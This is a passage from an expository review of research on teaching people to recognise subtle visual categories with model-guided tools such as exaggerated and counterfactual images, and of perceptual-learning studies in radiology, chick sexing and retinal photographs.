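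Arrows had helped simulated learners on every task, but they helped people less. On each task, the method with arrows was only among the best two of the three methods tested. The bugs caused particular trouble because people found the small differences in size hard to notice, even with an arrow pointing to the relevant part. One kind, the "weevil", had a medium-sized head and body, and the other kind did not.

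## Does altering the images themselves help people learn?

An arrow pointing at a weevil's head doesn't much help someone who can't see that the head is a different size, but a teacher could redraw the picture to exaggerate the difference. Talbot and colleagues automated this in L-WISE (Logit-Weighted Image Selection and Enhancement), posted in December 2024 and published in 2025. As mentioned earlier, L-WISE starts learners on easier, exaggerated images. The lessons taught true labels, and the researchers used a neural network to determine what to exaggerate and which images were easy.

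### Why the network has to see somewhat as people do

Altering an image until an ordinary network is more certain of its category doesn't exaggerate the category in a way people can see. Changes too faint for people to notice can completely alter the network's answer or make it far more confident.

Talbot and colleagues therefore used a robustified network, which is trained to resist small changes to its input. During training, a program repeatedly searches for the small alteration to each picture that would most increase the network's error, and the network is trained to classify the altered picture correctly. Patterns that a faint alteration would wipe out don't work under this training, so the network learns more stable ones, which turn out to be closer to what people notice.

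In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo altered pictures so that a network would classify them as something else, then asked people what the pictures showed. Small alterations designed with ordinary networks hardly affected people's answers. When the alterations were designed with robustified networks, about 90% of answers no longer named the original category. That figure is for a "pixel budget" of 30, which means that the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value in a picture could be at most 30. A picture of the size Talbot and colleagues used has 150,528 colour values, so a budget of 30 spread evenly would change each value by about 8% of its range.

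Talbot and colleagues used a neural network to push photographs of animals towards their true category. They showed 62 people each photograph for 17 milliseconds and asked which of 16 kinds of animal they had seen. People got 75% of the original photographs right, and 84% after the network had exaggerated them with a budget of 20, which limits the size of the alterations. Alterations of the same size from an ordinary network made almost no difference. Standard tools for improving contrast and lighting didn't help either, though they changed the pixels more.

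Making a network more resistant to alterations doesn't always make its exaggerations more helpful. Networks trained against alterations with a budget of 3 produced more helpful exaggerations of animals than networks trained with a budget of 1 or 10. But for moths, skin lesions and tissue slides, the networks couldn't learn the task at a budget of 3, so the researchers had to reduce it to 1. The difference between two similar moths may be so small that a network that learned to ignore small changes would have to ignore it too.

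L-WISE needs a robustified network, which also limits what it can show about machine concepts. If people learn well from its exaggerated images, they can learn distinctions that a network with roughly human sensitivities makes. An ordinary network may also use real patterns that people cannot see, but L-WISE is designed to exclude these patterns.

### How L-WISE builds a lesson

The network gives each category a raw score, called a logit, which it normally converts into a probability. The logit for an image's true category indicates how easy the image is for people. In the animal experiment, it separated people's correct answers from their mistakes with an AUC of 0.72. It did better than all the earlier difficulty measures that Talbot and colleagues tried, even in combination, although nobody had trained the network on human mistakes.

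The same scores guide the exaggeration. If x is the original image, δ the alteration and ε the pixel budget, the algorithm looks for the alteration that does the following:

maximise over δ: L_true(x + δ) − average of L_other(x + δ), with the size of δ at most ε

L_true is the logit for the true category, and L_other represents those for the other categories in the lesson. Suppose a photograph scores 4 for its true species and 3, 2 and 1 for three others. The algorithm starts from 4 − 2 = 2. If it can raise the true score by 1 and lower each other score by 1, the difference doubles to 4.

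To find such an alteration, the algorithm calculates the gradient, which shows how much a slight change to each colour value would increase this difference. It then adjusts all the values slightly to increase the difference, recalculates the gradient and repeats, shrinking the total alteration whenever it exceeds the budget. For a budget of 8, it runs 16 rounds.

A lesson has 128 training images in eight blocks of 16. The exaggeration halves from one block to the next, while the pool of images expands from the easiest tenth of each category to the whole collection:

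| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest share of images in the pool | 10% | 25% | 40% | 55% | 70% | 85% | 100% |
| Pixel budget for exaggeration | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The learner named each image and then saw the correct answer. The held-out test had 40 randomly chosen, unaltered images. For moths and skin lesions, the researchers replaced the real names with "Ajax", "Eris", "Leda" and "Tyro", assigned at random, so the names gave learners no clues.

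### Moths, skin lesions and colon tissue

Talbot and colleagues tested L-WISE on four related species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion (melanoma, another cancer and two harmless growths), and slides of harmless or precancerous colon growths. About 30 people took each version of a lesson, with about 60 in the control groups for moths and skin lesions. The control groups studied random, unaltered images.

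| Task | Chance | Control | L-WISE | Training time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moths | 25% | 47% | 60% | 20% |
| Skin lesions | 25% | 38% | 47% | 23% |
| Colon tissue | 50% | about 64% | about 68% | 22% |

The gains with moths and lesions are large compared with the likely error. The gain with colon tissue is less certain (p = 0.023). Accuracy rose for every category in all three tasks, so people weren't just learning to spot one easy category. They were still far from mastering any of the tasks after less than 15 minutes of training. The L-WISE scores, rescaled to account for guessing, were 0.47 for moths, 0.29 for lesions and about 0.36 for tissue.

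To find out which parts of the method mattered, other groups got only the exaggeration or only the easier images. For some of them, the researchers also shuffled the first six blocks, so that learners saw the same kinds of images without the progression from easy to hard:

| Training images | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Random and unaltered | 47% | 38% |
| Exaggerated, fading over time | 58% | 45% |
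| Exaggerated, shuffled | 53% | 39% |
| Easier, becoming harder | 49% | 44% |
| Easier, shuffled | 58% | 45% |
| Full L-WISE | 60% | 47% |

Shuffling removed about half of the exaggerated images' benefit with moths and nearly all of it with lesions. Easier images worked at least as well in shuffled order, and significantly better with moths. They apparently helped because people saw more clear examples, regardless of when those examples appeared. Similarly, Patil and colleagues had found that with line lengths, people learned better from examples far from the boundary than from examples close to it.

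Full L-WISE had the highest score in both tasks, but it wasn't significantly better than fading exaggeration alone or shuffled easy images alone. Learners given both techniques together did finish 5 or 6% sooner than the next fastest group. Talbot and colleagues suggest that the techniques overlap because both give learners clearer features and fewer distractions. In one animal photograph, for example, the network blurred or nearly erased the buffalo standing behind an antelope.

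Exaggeration is meant to show people what to look for, rather than just where to look, as a heat map does. In one of the researchers' examples, the network enlarged the dot in the middle of each wing of the moth *Idaea biselata*. People taught with L-WISE recognised only 42% of these moths in the test, compared with 36% for the control group. For *Idaea seriata*, the figures were 63% and 43%. The experiment was too small to compare species reliably, but the most visible exaggeration may not be the most useful. It's also unknown whether exaggeration teaches better than heat maps, because nobody in these experiments learned with heat maps.

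### Turning a Monarch into a Viceroy

A learner who sees an exaggerated Viceroy still has to work out how a Monarch would differ from it. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues, 2025) let people see both versions of the same butterfly. Its system, DIFFusion, turns a real image into its counterpart from another category while keeping everything else as similar as possible.

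An altered image is a counterfactual like the highlighted pairs of birds described earlier, but it shows one animal instead of two. In *SCOUT*, people who saw only the relevant regions of bird photographs later scored 95%, compared with 77% for people who saw the whole photographs and 60% for people who saw random regions. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal and colleagues, 2019) had found a smaller and statistically weak advantage, 79% with explanations and 71% without. In both studies, though, learners had to compare two different birds, which could also differ in pose, lighting and background.

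DIFFusion relies on a diffusion model, a program that makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. A list of numbers describing the desired image guides the process. DIFFusion first works out what noise would lead the model to reproduce the original photograph. It then changes the description:

new description = original description + ω × (average for the target category − average for the original category)

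Finally, it runs the model again with the same noise and the new description. Keeping the noise preserves the butterfly's pose and surroundings, and the new description changes its species.

The number ω sets the strength of the change. At 0, the model reproduces the original. Suppose one number in the description averages 0.2 for Monarchs and 0.5 for Viceroys. With ω at 1, a Monarch whose number is 0.25 would move to 0.55. Chiquier and colleagues set ω to 2 for butterflies and black holes, which would move that Monarch's number to 0.85, so DIFFusion also exaggerates the difference between classes.

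The method needs only images sorted into categories, not matched pairs of images or a description in words. For most collections, using more than about 50 images per category didn't bring the results any closer to the originals. The method is therefore practical for distinctions that experts can label but can't explain.

### Learning to tell black holes apart

Chiquier and colleagues tested DIFFusion on Monarchs and Viceroys, and on two kinds of simulated black hole known as MAD and SANE. Both tests used true labels, which for the black holes are known from how each simulation was run. The researchers say astronomers had no established visual features for telling the two kinds of black hole apart.

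Thirty students, none of whom knew either subject, volunteered in return for baked goods. They formed three groups of ten. One group studied labelled images for three minutes. Another studied labelled images for one minute, then spent two minutes on counterfactuals made by the best competing method. The third did the same with counterfactuals from DIFFusion. Everyone then classified 50 test images. These are the average scores, with standard deviations in brackets:

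| Study material | Black holes | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 78.6% (13.7) | 61.6% (22.8) |
| With counterfactuals from the competing method | 77.2% (11.5) | 62.8% (16.8) |
| With counterfactuals from DIFFusion | 90.8% (4.8) | 87.8% (10.4) |

DIFFusion's advantage over labelled images is statistically significant for both black holes (p = 0.016) and butterflies (p = 0.004), though the size of the advantage is uncertain with only ten people per group. Counterfactuals from the competing method didn't help, so the benefit didn't come simply from seeing generated images or from a more varied lesson. Scores also varied less among people who used DIFFusion, and nine of the ten who used it to learn about butterflies scored above 80%.

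The black-hole result is some of the more direct evidence that people can learn a distinction nobody has described. However, people who only looked at labelled images for three minutes scored 79%, when guessing would have given about 50%, so the difference evidently wasn't hard to see. The generated images suggested that SANE black holes have more even wisps and a less prominent bright ring. Chiquier and colleagues measured only accuracy, so we don't know whether people relied on those features or how long they remembered what they had learned.

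### Generated images in medical training

Medical researchers have tried similar images on students and doctors, usually with weaker experimental designs. Dolezal, Wolk and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning generates synthetic cancer histology for explainability and education*, taught six pathology residents to distinguish two kinds of thyroid tumour that experienced pathologists find hard to tell apart. The tumours differ in which genes are active, and a classifier could detect this difference in tissue slides with an AUC of 0.97.

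Their generator made tissue images from random numbers and a category label. The same random numbers with two different labels gave a pair of images with a similar layout. The classifier confidently recognised both categories in about 41% of the pairs, and an expert chose teaching material from these. In a one-hour session, the residents studied such pairs, watched videos of one kind of tumour gradually changing into the other, and generated images of their own.

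One reason to teach with whole images is that heat maps were poor at showing what distinguished these tumours. They could mark a dark nucleus, but not a difference in how the whole tissue was arranged.

The residents' accuracy on real images rose from 72.7% before the session to 79.0% after it (p = 0.021, one-sided test). They had attended a standard lecture before the first test. But the study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from reviewing the same material or from practice with the test, as Dolezal and colleagues acknowledge.

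The residents improved more on images that the classifier had recognised confidently (from 74% to 83%) than on less clear ones (from 71% to 75%, which was not significant). They may have learned to use some of the same features as the classifier, or clear images may just be easier for everyone. The researchers used only images that the classifier got right, so the test can't show whether the residents had learned the true labels or the classifier's outputs.

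*Generative adversarial networks synthetic optical coherence tomography images as an education tool*, a randomised trial from 2024, compared teaching with generated retinal scans to teaching with real ones. Twenty medical students and 20 trainee eye doctors spent half an hour learning to recognise diseases of the macula, the central part of the retina. The group taught with generated scans and the group taught with real ones both scored about 92 or 93 at the end, and the generated-scan group still scored 92 a week later. This suggests that generated scans can substitute for real ones, at least for diseases that people can learn quickly. The trial didn't test whether altering a scan makes it a better teaching example than the original.

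In *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* (Mohr, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 42 medical students and doctors each completed 18 trials. On each trial, they saw a real chest X-ray showing healthy lungs, pneumonia or fluid around the lungs, followed by two altered versions, one for each of the other conditions. They then had to say which version showed a particular condition. Their accuracy, measured by how close they moved a slider to the correct answer, was 6.8% higher in the second half of the trials than in the first (p = 0.04).

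This is weak evidence of learning about X-rays. Participants received no feedback, there was no control group, and nobody tested them on new, real X-rays afterwards. They may simply have got used to the task. Answers were marked against the condition the generator was meant to draw, so a participant could lose points because the generator had drawn it badly. In another part of the study, participants judged real X-rays more accurately than generated ones.

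Other researchers have made convincing images without yet testing them on learners. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* (2025) reports that eye specialists could hardly tell its altered retinal images from real ones. *And Artificial Intelligence Created the Polyps…*, a 2026 commentary on generated images of bowel polyps, describes them as a proof of concept and calls for a study of whether training on them makes doctors more accurate. A realistic image isn't necessarily instructive, since it may not show the difference that learners need to see.

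### When altered images teach the wrong thing

Training can fail to help if the images are exaggerated too strongly. In a pilot experiment with skin lesions, Talbot and colleagues tested an early version of L-WISE that began with a pixel budget of 20 instead of 8 and reduced it in equal steps. Learners' accuracy dropped suddenly near the end of training, when the exaggeration stopped, and they did no better on the test than the control group. The researchers suspect that people had learned to recognise exaggerated features and then missed the subtler versions in ordinary images.

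Exaggeration can also make a category look more uniform than it is. When large changes to the images were allowed, harmless moles all turned into smooth, even blobs. This emphasizes a real difference from melanomas, which tend to be asymmetric with irregular borders, but it hides how much harmless moles vary. Someone who had seen only the blobs might mistake an irregular but harmless mole for a cancer. In experiments by Nosofsky and colleagues, people classified new rocks better after studying a broad range of each type, which suggests the same danger.

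Any bias in a collection of images can carry over into the teaching. The skin-lesion images overwhelmingly show pale skin, and melanoma tends to look different on darker skin. A network trained on them might alter every melanoma to look more like a typical one on pale skin, and doctors who learned from the altered images could become worse at recognising the disease in patients with darker skin. Choosing easy images carries a similar risk, because the images that are clearest to the network may all come from one part of the category.

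DIFFusion can reveal this kind of bias in an image collection. When Chiquier and colleagues used it to turn images of squirreltail, a grass of dry places, into images of Canada wild rye, which grows in wetter ones, the background changed more than the plant. The method had picked up differences in where people photograph the two grasses. With dachshunds and corgis, it mainly changed the dogs, even though that collection mixed jungle and desert backgrounds. A researcher who saw the altered grasses would know to distrust the collection, but a novice might conclude that the background distinguishes the grasses.

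Dolezal and colleagues had this problem with lung tumours. Some of their generated image pairs contained no tumour, and in some the main sign of one cancer was an orange tint. They recommend that an expert check all generated images before using them to teach. An expert can do that for thyroid tumours because pathologists already know many of the relevant features, but nobody could check the black hole images in the same way.

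A network can also add features that were not in the original photograph. In one of the exaggerated animal photographs, something resembling a second antelope appeared in the foreground. Talbot and colleagues note that an added feature might mislead learners, though it might also convey something useful about the category.

Talbot and colleagues and Chiquier and colleagues both tested people on real, unaltered images. This guards against invented features, because a difference that exists only in generated images can't help anyone sort real ones. It protects less against bias. If the test photographs of grasses came from the same collection as the lesson, someone who had learned only to look at the background would still score well. To catch that mistake, the test would need photographs in which the two grasses grow in the same kind of place.

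## How much can people learn to see through training in radiology and similar work?

Twenty images are very few compared with the years of training that radiologists get. Psychologists have studied how much of radiologists' skill comes from practice alone. Perceptual learning is a lasting improvement, through practice, in the ability to tell stimuli apart. Medical experiments on perceptual learning teach true labels, such as a fracture confirmed by surgery, and usually don't involve a model. They show how much people who know nothing about the subject can learn from repetition and feedback.

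In many laboratory experiments, people practise on simple patterns, such as stripes at a slight angle. Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* that the improvement is often limited to the angle or position people practised. A radiologist, however, needs a skill that carries over to new patients. In *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017) assume that early stages of vision register simple features, and that practice makes later stages give more weight to the useful ones. The resulting skill can be hard to put into words. Most people can tell a man's face from a woman's, for example, but would struggle to list the cues they use.

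### Finding breast cancer from feedback alone

In *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, Hegdé (2020) taught people with no medical background to find cancer in mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. ("Deep learning" in the title refers to the people's own learning, since they learned from labelled images as a neural network does.) On each trial, participants looked at one mammogram for as long as they liked and pressed a button for "cancer" or "no cancer". They heard a sound only if they were correct. Nobody told them what cancer looks like or where it was in the image.

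Half of the collection's 1,264 mammograms showed cancer, and the other half showed harmless abnormalities that had looked suspicious enough for doctors to call the patient back. Hegdé set aside 48 images for tests before and after training.

Participants practised in blocks of 48 images until they reached a set standard in three blocks in a row on one day. The standard was a d′ (d-prime) of 1.35, where

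d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of cancers that a person reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless images that the person calls cancer. The function z turns each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Someone with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25% has a d′ of 0.67 − (−0.67), or about 1.35. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. If half the images show cancer and a person favours neither answer, a d′ of 1 means 69% correct and a d′ of 2 means 84%.

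Fourteen people finished the training. They needed 24.7 blocks on average, or nearly 1,200 images, with a range of 576 to 1,872. All 14 did significantly better on the final test, which gave no feedback, than before training. At best they reached a d′ of 2.5 to 3, equivalent to about 89 to 93% correct.

Even the fastest of these learners needed 576 images to meet the standard. A test after the first 20 images would probably have made the task look impossible for nearly everyone.

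Training ended only when people reached the standard, which makes the success of all 14 less impressive. Three others left this experiment before reaching it. If none of them could ever have learned, the failure rate would be 3 in 17, or 18%. The cancers were also among the easiest kinds to see, either specks of calcium or distinct lumps. Nobody took a delayed test, so it is unknown how long the skill lasted.

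Hegdé also tracked people's eye movements. Before training, people looked at whatever stood out in the image, such as dense tissue. Afterwards, they had learned to look more often at the region that radiologists had marked as cancer, although they had never seen the marks, or an arrow or heat map pointing to it.

Outlining the suspicious region still seemed to help. In a second experiment, 11 other people could look at each mammogram again after answering, with the region outlined. They reached the standard after 14.9 blocks on average, 40% fewer than the first group. But they also used a sharper screen, so the outlines may not explain all of the improvement.

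### Learning an overall impression

Radiologists can often sense that a mammogram is abnormal after a glance of half a second or less. They do better than chance even with images that contain no visible cancer, such as a scan of a woman's healthy breast when her other breast has a tumour. Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) call this impression the gist of abnormality. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, they tested whether novices could learn it.

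Fifteen people completed nine online sessions of 720 mammograms each, about nine hours of practice. In each session, 40% of the images were normal, 30% showed cancer, and 30% showed no cancer but came from a woman who had it in the other breast or developed it later. After rating each image, people learned whether it was normal or abnormal. The tests used 200 other images, shown for half a second each without feedback:

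| | Before training | After training | 7 to 10 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Equivalent accuracy | 55% | 57% | 55% |
| AUC | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

After almost 6,500 images, people had gained about two percentage points, which may have been due to chance (p = 0.077). The gain had disappeared about a week later.

Raat and colleagues then divided the participants by whether their d′ tended to rise or fall over the nine training sessions. It rose for nine people, whom the researchers call learners, and fell for six. About half the group would have shown a rising trend by chance even if nobody had learned anything, so this split doesn't show that 60% of people can learn the gist of abnormality. The separate tests are better evidence. On those, the nine learners' d′ increased by 0.21 (p = 0.009), and they improved on images without visible cancer as well as on the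 others. But they too had lost most of the gain by the last test.

The learners' ratings also moved closer to those of a neural network trained to detect breast cancer. For the version of the network that used heat maps, the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.32. But the feedback came from patients' records, not from the network, so the ratings may have moved closer only because they became more accurate.

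Raat and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that people can pick up signals that current networks don't capture well. On images without visible cancer, one version of the network performed at chance (AUC 0.51), but the version with heat maps reached 0.68. Participants averaged 0.59 across all kinds of images.

### Hips, lungs and the number of images

Hip fractures were much easier. Chen and colleagues recruited 142 novices for six experiments on judging whether a hip X-ray showed a fracture. After a mistake, the novices saw the image again, with arrows pointing to any fracture they had missed. Two of the groups took a test before training and scored 56%, slightly above chance. The most training any group received was 640 images, shown once on each of two days. Marris, Perfors and colleagues (2023) report in *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training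 methods* that this brought average accuracy on new images to about 90%, compared with 94% for experts.

The best novices did as well as qualified radiologists. Chen and colleagues picked the top five novices in each experiment by their scores on the first half of the final test, then used only their second-half scores so that luck in the first half would not inflate the result. They estimate that such novices need about 1,120 images, or 52 minutes of practice, to match the radiologists. However, only five radiologists took the test, and an hour of practice on hip X-rays does not prepare novices for the rest of a radiologist's work.

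The researchers excluded nine people, 8% of the participants in the first five experiments, because they scored 50% or less throughout. The researchers took these scores as a sign of not trying, but some of the nine may have been trying and failing.

Practice can also help people who already know some medicine. Chen and colleagues describe a computer module by Krasne, Kellman and others, in which first- and second-year medical students sorted 261 microscope images of skin into normal and diseased. Half the students finished within 15 minutes, and average accuracy rose by about 13%.

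Lung tumours were harder to learn to see. Sha and colleagues trained sixty novices for four days, with 180 trials a day. On each trial, the novices saw two chest X-rays, chose the one with a tumour and clicked where they thought it was, then saw the right answers. The tests showed one X-ray at a time. In the largest experiment, which tested 24 people on X-rays they had never seen, sensitivity (d′) rose from 0.08 to 0.74.

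| Task | People | Training trials | Equivalent accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium specks and lumps in the breast (Hegdé) | 14 | 576 to 1,872 | 89 to 93% at best |
| Hip fractures (Chen and colleagues) | 23 | 1,280 | about 90% |
| Lung tumours (Sha and colleagues) | 24 | 720 | 64% |
| Abnormal mammograms at a glance (Raat and colleagues) | 15 | 6,480 | 57% |

The group with by far the most practice did worst. Within a task, more images generally brought higher scores, but across tasks, scores depended more on how visible the difference was and how long people had to look. Visibility also mattered among the lung tumours. After training, people reported a tumour in 66% of new X-rays with the most obvious kind. They did so in only 41% of those with the subtlest kind, the same rate as for healthy X-rays, so they had not learned to detect the subtlest tumours.

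### What carries over to new images

Medical images with confirmed diagnoses are expensive, so it matters whether people can learn from a small set. Among participants who studied lung X-rays, some practised on 30 pairs of images and others on 60, for the same number of trials. Those with 30 pairs did better on the images they had practised on, but both groups improved equally on new ones. People who saw 320 hip images twice learned as much as people who saw 640 once. In the experiments on rocks, people did better after studying a broad range. The results with medical images conflict with this less than they seem to, because 30 tumours from 30 patients already differ a good deal.

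Sha and colleagues also tested what people had learned by showing them only parts of the X-rays. With the tumour cut out, people could still pick out the abnormal X-rays they had trained on, but not new ones, presumably because they remembered details such as a dark rib cage. When they saw only the tumour, they improved slightly and inconsistently. When they saw the tumour with a little of the tissue around it, they did better on both old and new X-rays. They had probably learned to use the contrast between a tumour and its surroundings, and could apply this to new X-rays.

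People who learn to recognise features in parts of an image may still struggle with whole images. *Confocal Microscopy for Intraoperative Margin Assessment of Lumpectomies by Surgeons* (2025) describes a surgeon who learned to recognise cancer in microscope images of breast tissue. After 74 minutes of practice with small patches, the surgeon scored 90 or 100%. After more than two further hours, the surgeon's accuracy on whole images was 55%, and the surgeon then met an expert for advice on matters such as magnification. This is one person's experience, but it shows why a test should resemble the task people will eventually do.

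### Easy images or hard ones?

Some neural networks learn faster from difficult examples, so Chen and colleagues expected people to do the same. They took 62 X-rays that earlier participants had often got wrong and showed each one four times. People trained on these did worse than people who had seen 200 ordinary X-rays once each. Having only 62 different images may partly explain this, though repetition did no harm in the later comparison.

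Hornsby and Love (2014), in *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, trained people on an "idealised" set, containing only mammograms that others had found easy to classify. These trainees did better on the test than people trained on a representative mixture, except on images very unlike the training ones. Hornsby and Love suggest that people recall only a few old images when they judge a new one, so they may happen to recall ambiguous ones and misjudge it. L-WISE's easier skin-lesion images also helped learners.

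Clear examples might work best at the start, with difficult ones later. Roads, Xu and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images*, where 62 students learned to tell melanomas from harmless skin lesions. To measure difficulty, the researchers first asked 112 crowdworkers which lesions looked most alike. They then calculated, for each lesion,

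ease = total similarity to lesions in its own category / total similarity to all other lesions

The hardest harmless lesions in the training set averaged 0.43, so they looked more like melanomas than like other harmless lesions. All the students completed 384 trials with the same images. Half saw them from easy to hard and half from hard to easy.

Both groups improved by about the same amount. Two weeks later, both had lost some of what they had learned, but the group that started with easy images had lost less on easy and medium images. An earlier experiment with striped patterns had found an advantage in starting with hard items. According to *Initial training with difficult items does not facilitate category learning* (2018), that result was probably a false positive, since it did not replicate in four new experiments.

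### One rule for sexing chicks

A short explanation can sometimes replace a lot of practice. Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females soon after hatching, about a month before the birds start to look different. Professional chick sexers open the vent of a day-old chick to expose a bump the size of a pinhead, look at it for about half a second and decide. They sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that many of them claim to have no idea how they do it.

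In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) describe how they learned to tell male chicks' bumps from female ones. For almost 20 years, Biederman had occasionally studied a published figure with 18 pictures of the bumps, males on the left and females on the right, without working out the difference. He and Shiffrar then visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each picture. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the male bumps bulged outwards and the female ones were flat or curved inwards. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference.

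They then asked 36 students and academics to sort the 18 pictures by sex. About half of them spent a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bump and said that males look round, like a ball, and females pointed or flat. Everyone then sorted the same pictures again in a different order. Nobody received feedback on their answers. Five professional sexers, with an average of 24 years in the job, also sorted the pictures:

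| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the rule | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59% | 54% |
| Professionals | 72% | – |

The novices who read the rule also began making mistakes on mostly the same pictures as the professionals. The correlation between how hard each picture was for the novices and for the professionals rose from 0.21 before the novices read the rule to 0.82 afterwards, so the two groups were probably relying on much the same cue.

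The professionals scored far below their usual 98% partly because the pictures were meant to illustrate rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the pictures by how common each type is, the professionals' score rose to 84% and the instructed novices' to 90%. The professionals also couldn't vary the pressure of their fingers and watch the bump change, as they do with live chicks. All five misjudged one female whose bump seemed to bulge because of the camera angle.

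The researchers did not test the novices on new pictures or live chicks. The novices saw the same 18 pictures before and after the instruction, and the researchers had found the rule by studying those pictures. The rule is unlikely to fit the pictures by accident, because it is so simple and some sexers already described males as round and females as pointy. The novices also had not learned to handle the birds.

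None of the professionals remembered seeing such a diagram during training. They had learned by sorting live chicks and having an expert check the results. By their own estimates, they reached 95% accuracy in about two and a half months but took two to six years to reach their best. They spent much of the extra time learning rare types, for which the simple rule may not work.

Biederman failed for almost 20 years to learn from labelled pictures a difference that takes a minute to explain. So people who cannot learn a category from examples may still be able to see what defines it if someone tells them where to look and what to look for. There may be nobody who can give them that explanation for a machine concept.

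The kind of difference also matters. Biederman and Shiffrar argue that people easily notice contrasts that look the same from almost any angle, such as a bulge against a hollow, but judge length and degree of curvature slowly and inaccurately. This would explain why arrows failed to teach people about the invented bugs, which differed in the size of their heads and bodies.

### When improvement stops

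Marris and colleagues trained 90 novices to grade the amount of fat in a liver from ultrasound images, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average grade from five experts served as the true label. The novices graded 100 images with feedback in each of four sessions. Their average error was 1.36 grades at the end of the first session, and 1.16, 1.11 and 1.07 at the end of the next three. The changes after the second session were not statistically significant.

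Although the curve was flat, the novices' errors on the final test were still about 0.4 or 0.5 of a grade larger than the experts'. The experts had some advantage, since Marris and colleagues measured each expert's error against the other four experts. Even so, without experts for comparison, the flat curve could have been mistaken for the limit of what people can see in these images. A flat curve would be much harder to interpret for a machine concept that nobody has learned before, because there would be no experts to compare with.

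Experts also reach plateaus. Raat and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists examined mammograms without a time limit and reached a d′ of 1.9, equivalent to about 83% correct. Hegdé's best novices scored higher, but on easier images. A figure like this is a practical ceiling for people with their current training and working conditions. Those conditions are often poor for perceptual learning, because feedback in medical work may come late or never.

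Some evidence suggests that experts could do better. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* (Trieu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the accuracy of cancer detection ranges from below 50% in developing countries to over 80% in developed ones. Differences in eyesight are unlikely to explain this gap. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (2019) cites several studies in which specialists in one part of the body were more accurate than general radiologists, perhaps because they receive prompt feedback from other specialists.

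Practising radiologists can also improve when they get more feedback. *Look how far we have come* describes BREAST, an online platform where radiologists and trainees read sets of mammograms to test and improve their accuracy. Among regular users, 83% of radiologists and all trainees got better at finding lesions. These users may be unusually keen to improve, so the platform might help others less.

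The chick pictures are the clearest example of people's performance levelling off below the limit of human vision. People with decades of practice scored 72% on them, while people with one minute of instruction scored 84%.

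## Can clinicians learn to see features that a model found first?

Biederman and Shiffrar could ask an expert chick sexer which part of each picture mattered, but when only a model can make a distinction, researchers have to study the model to work out what learners should look for.

Photographs of the retina are a good way to test whether clinicians can learn features that a model found first. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could tell a patient's sex from such a photograph with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors could not do this and, according to *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, had never imagined it was possible. Nearly every medical record gives the patient's sex, so true labels are plentiful. Doctors also have no existing rule for this task, so if they improve, they must have learned something new. The skill has no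 medical use, but the same teaching method might work for signs of disease.

In all the retina and hand X-ray experiments below, researchers taught people the true label, which was the patient's recorded sex, and used the model only to help decide what to point out.

### From pictures to hypotheses

In a 2023 study, Delavari and colleagues trained a network to predict sex from photographs of healthy eyes only, so that it could not rely on diseases that are more common in one sex. Heat maps of its decisions mostly marked the blood vessels and the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But a heat map cannot show which features of a vessel suggest that the person is male.

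The researchers therefore also used a program to alter photographs to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". The male versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs became sharper, while the discs in the female versions faded.

From these pictures, the researchers concluded that both the vessels and the disc might be more prominent in men. They turned these two ideas into 14 hypotheses that a computer could check by measurement. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, then retested nine on another 400. Five held up. This table gives the average difference between the sexes, in standard deviations:

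| Confirmed difference in men | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| More nodes in the vessel network, such as branching points | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More vessels in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 |

Every difference shrank in the second test. The difference in optic disc size, for example, fell from 0.71 to 0.12 and was no longer significant. Differences usually shrink like this when researchers use a small sample to choose which results to follow up, because the results they choose tend to be inflated by chance.

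Even the confirmed differences are small. In the second test, men averaged 349 nodes and women 333, but the standard deviation within each sex was more than 50. Suppose someone could count the nodes perfectly and always picked the photograph with more nodes as the man's. If the counts follow a bell curve, this person's accuracy on pairs would be

Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.30 / 1.41) ≈ 58%

where d is the difference in standard deviations and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value.

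### Fifteen minutes of teaching

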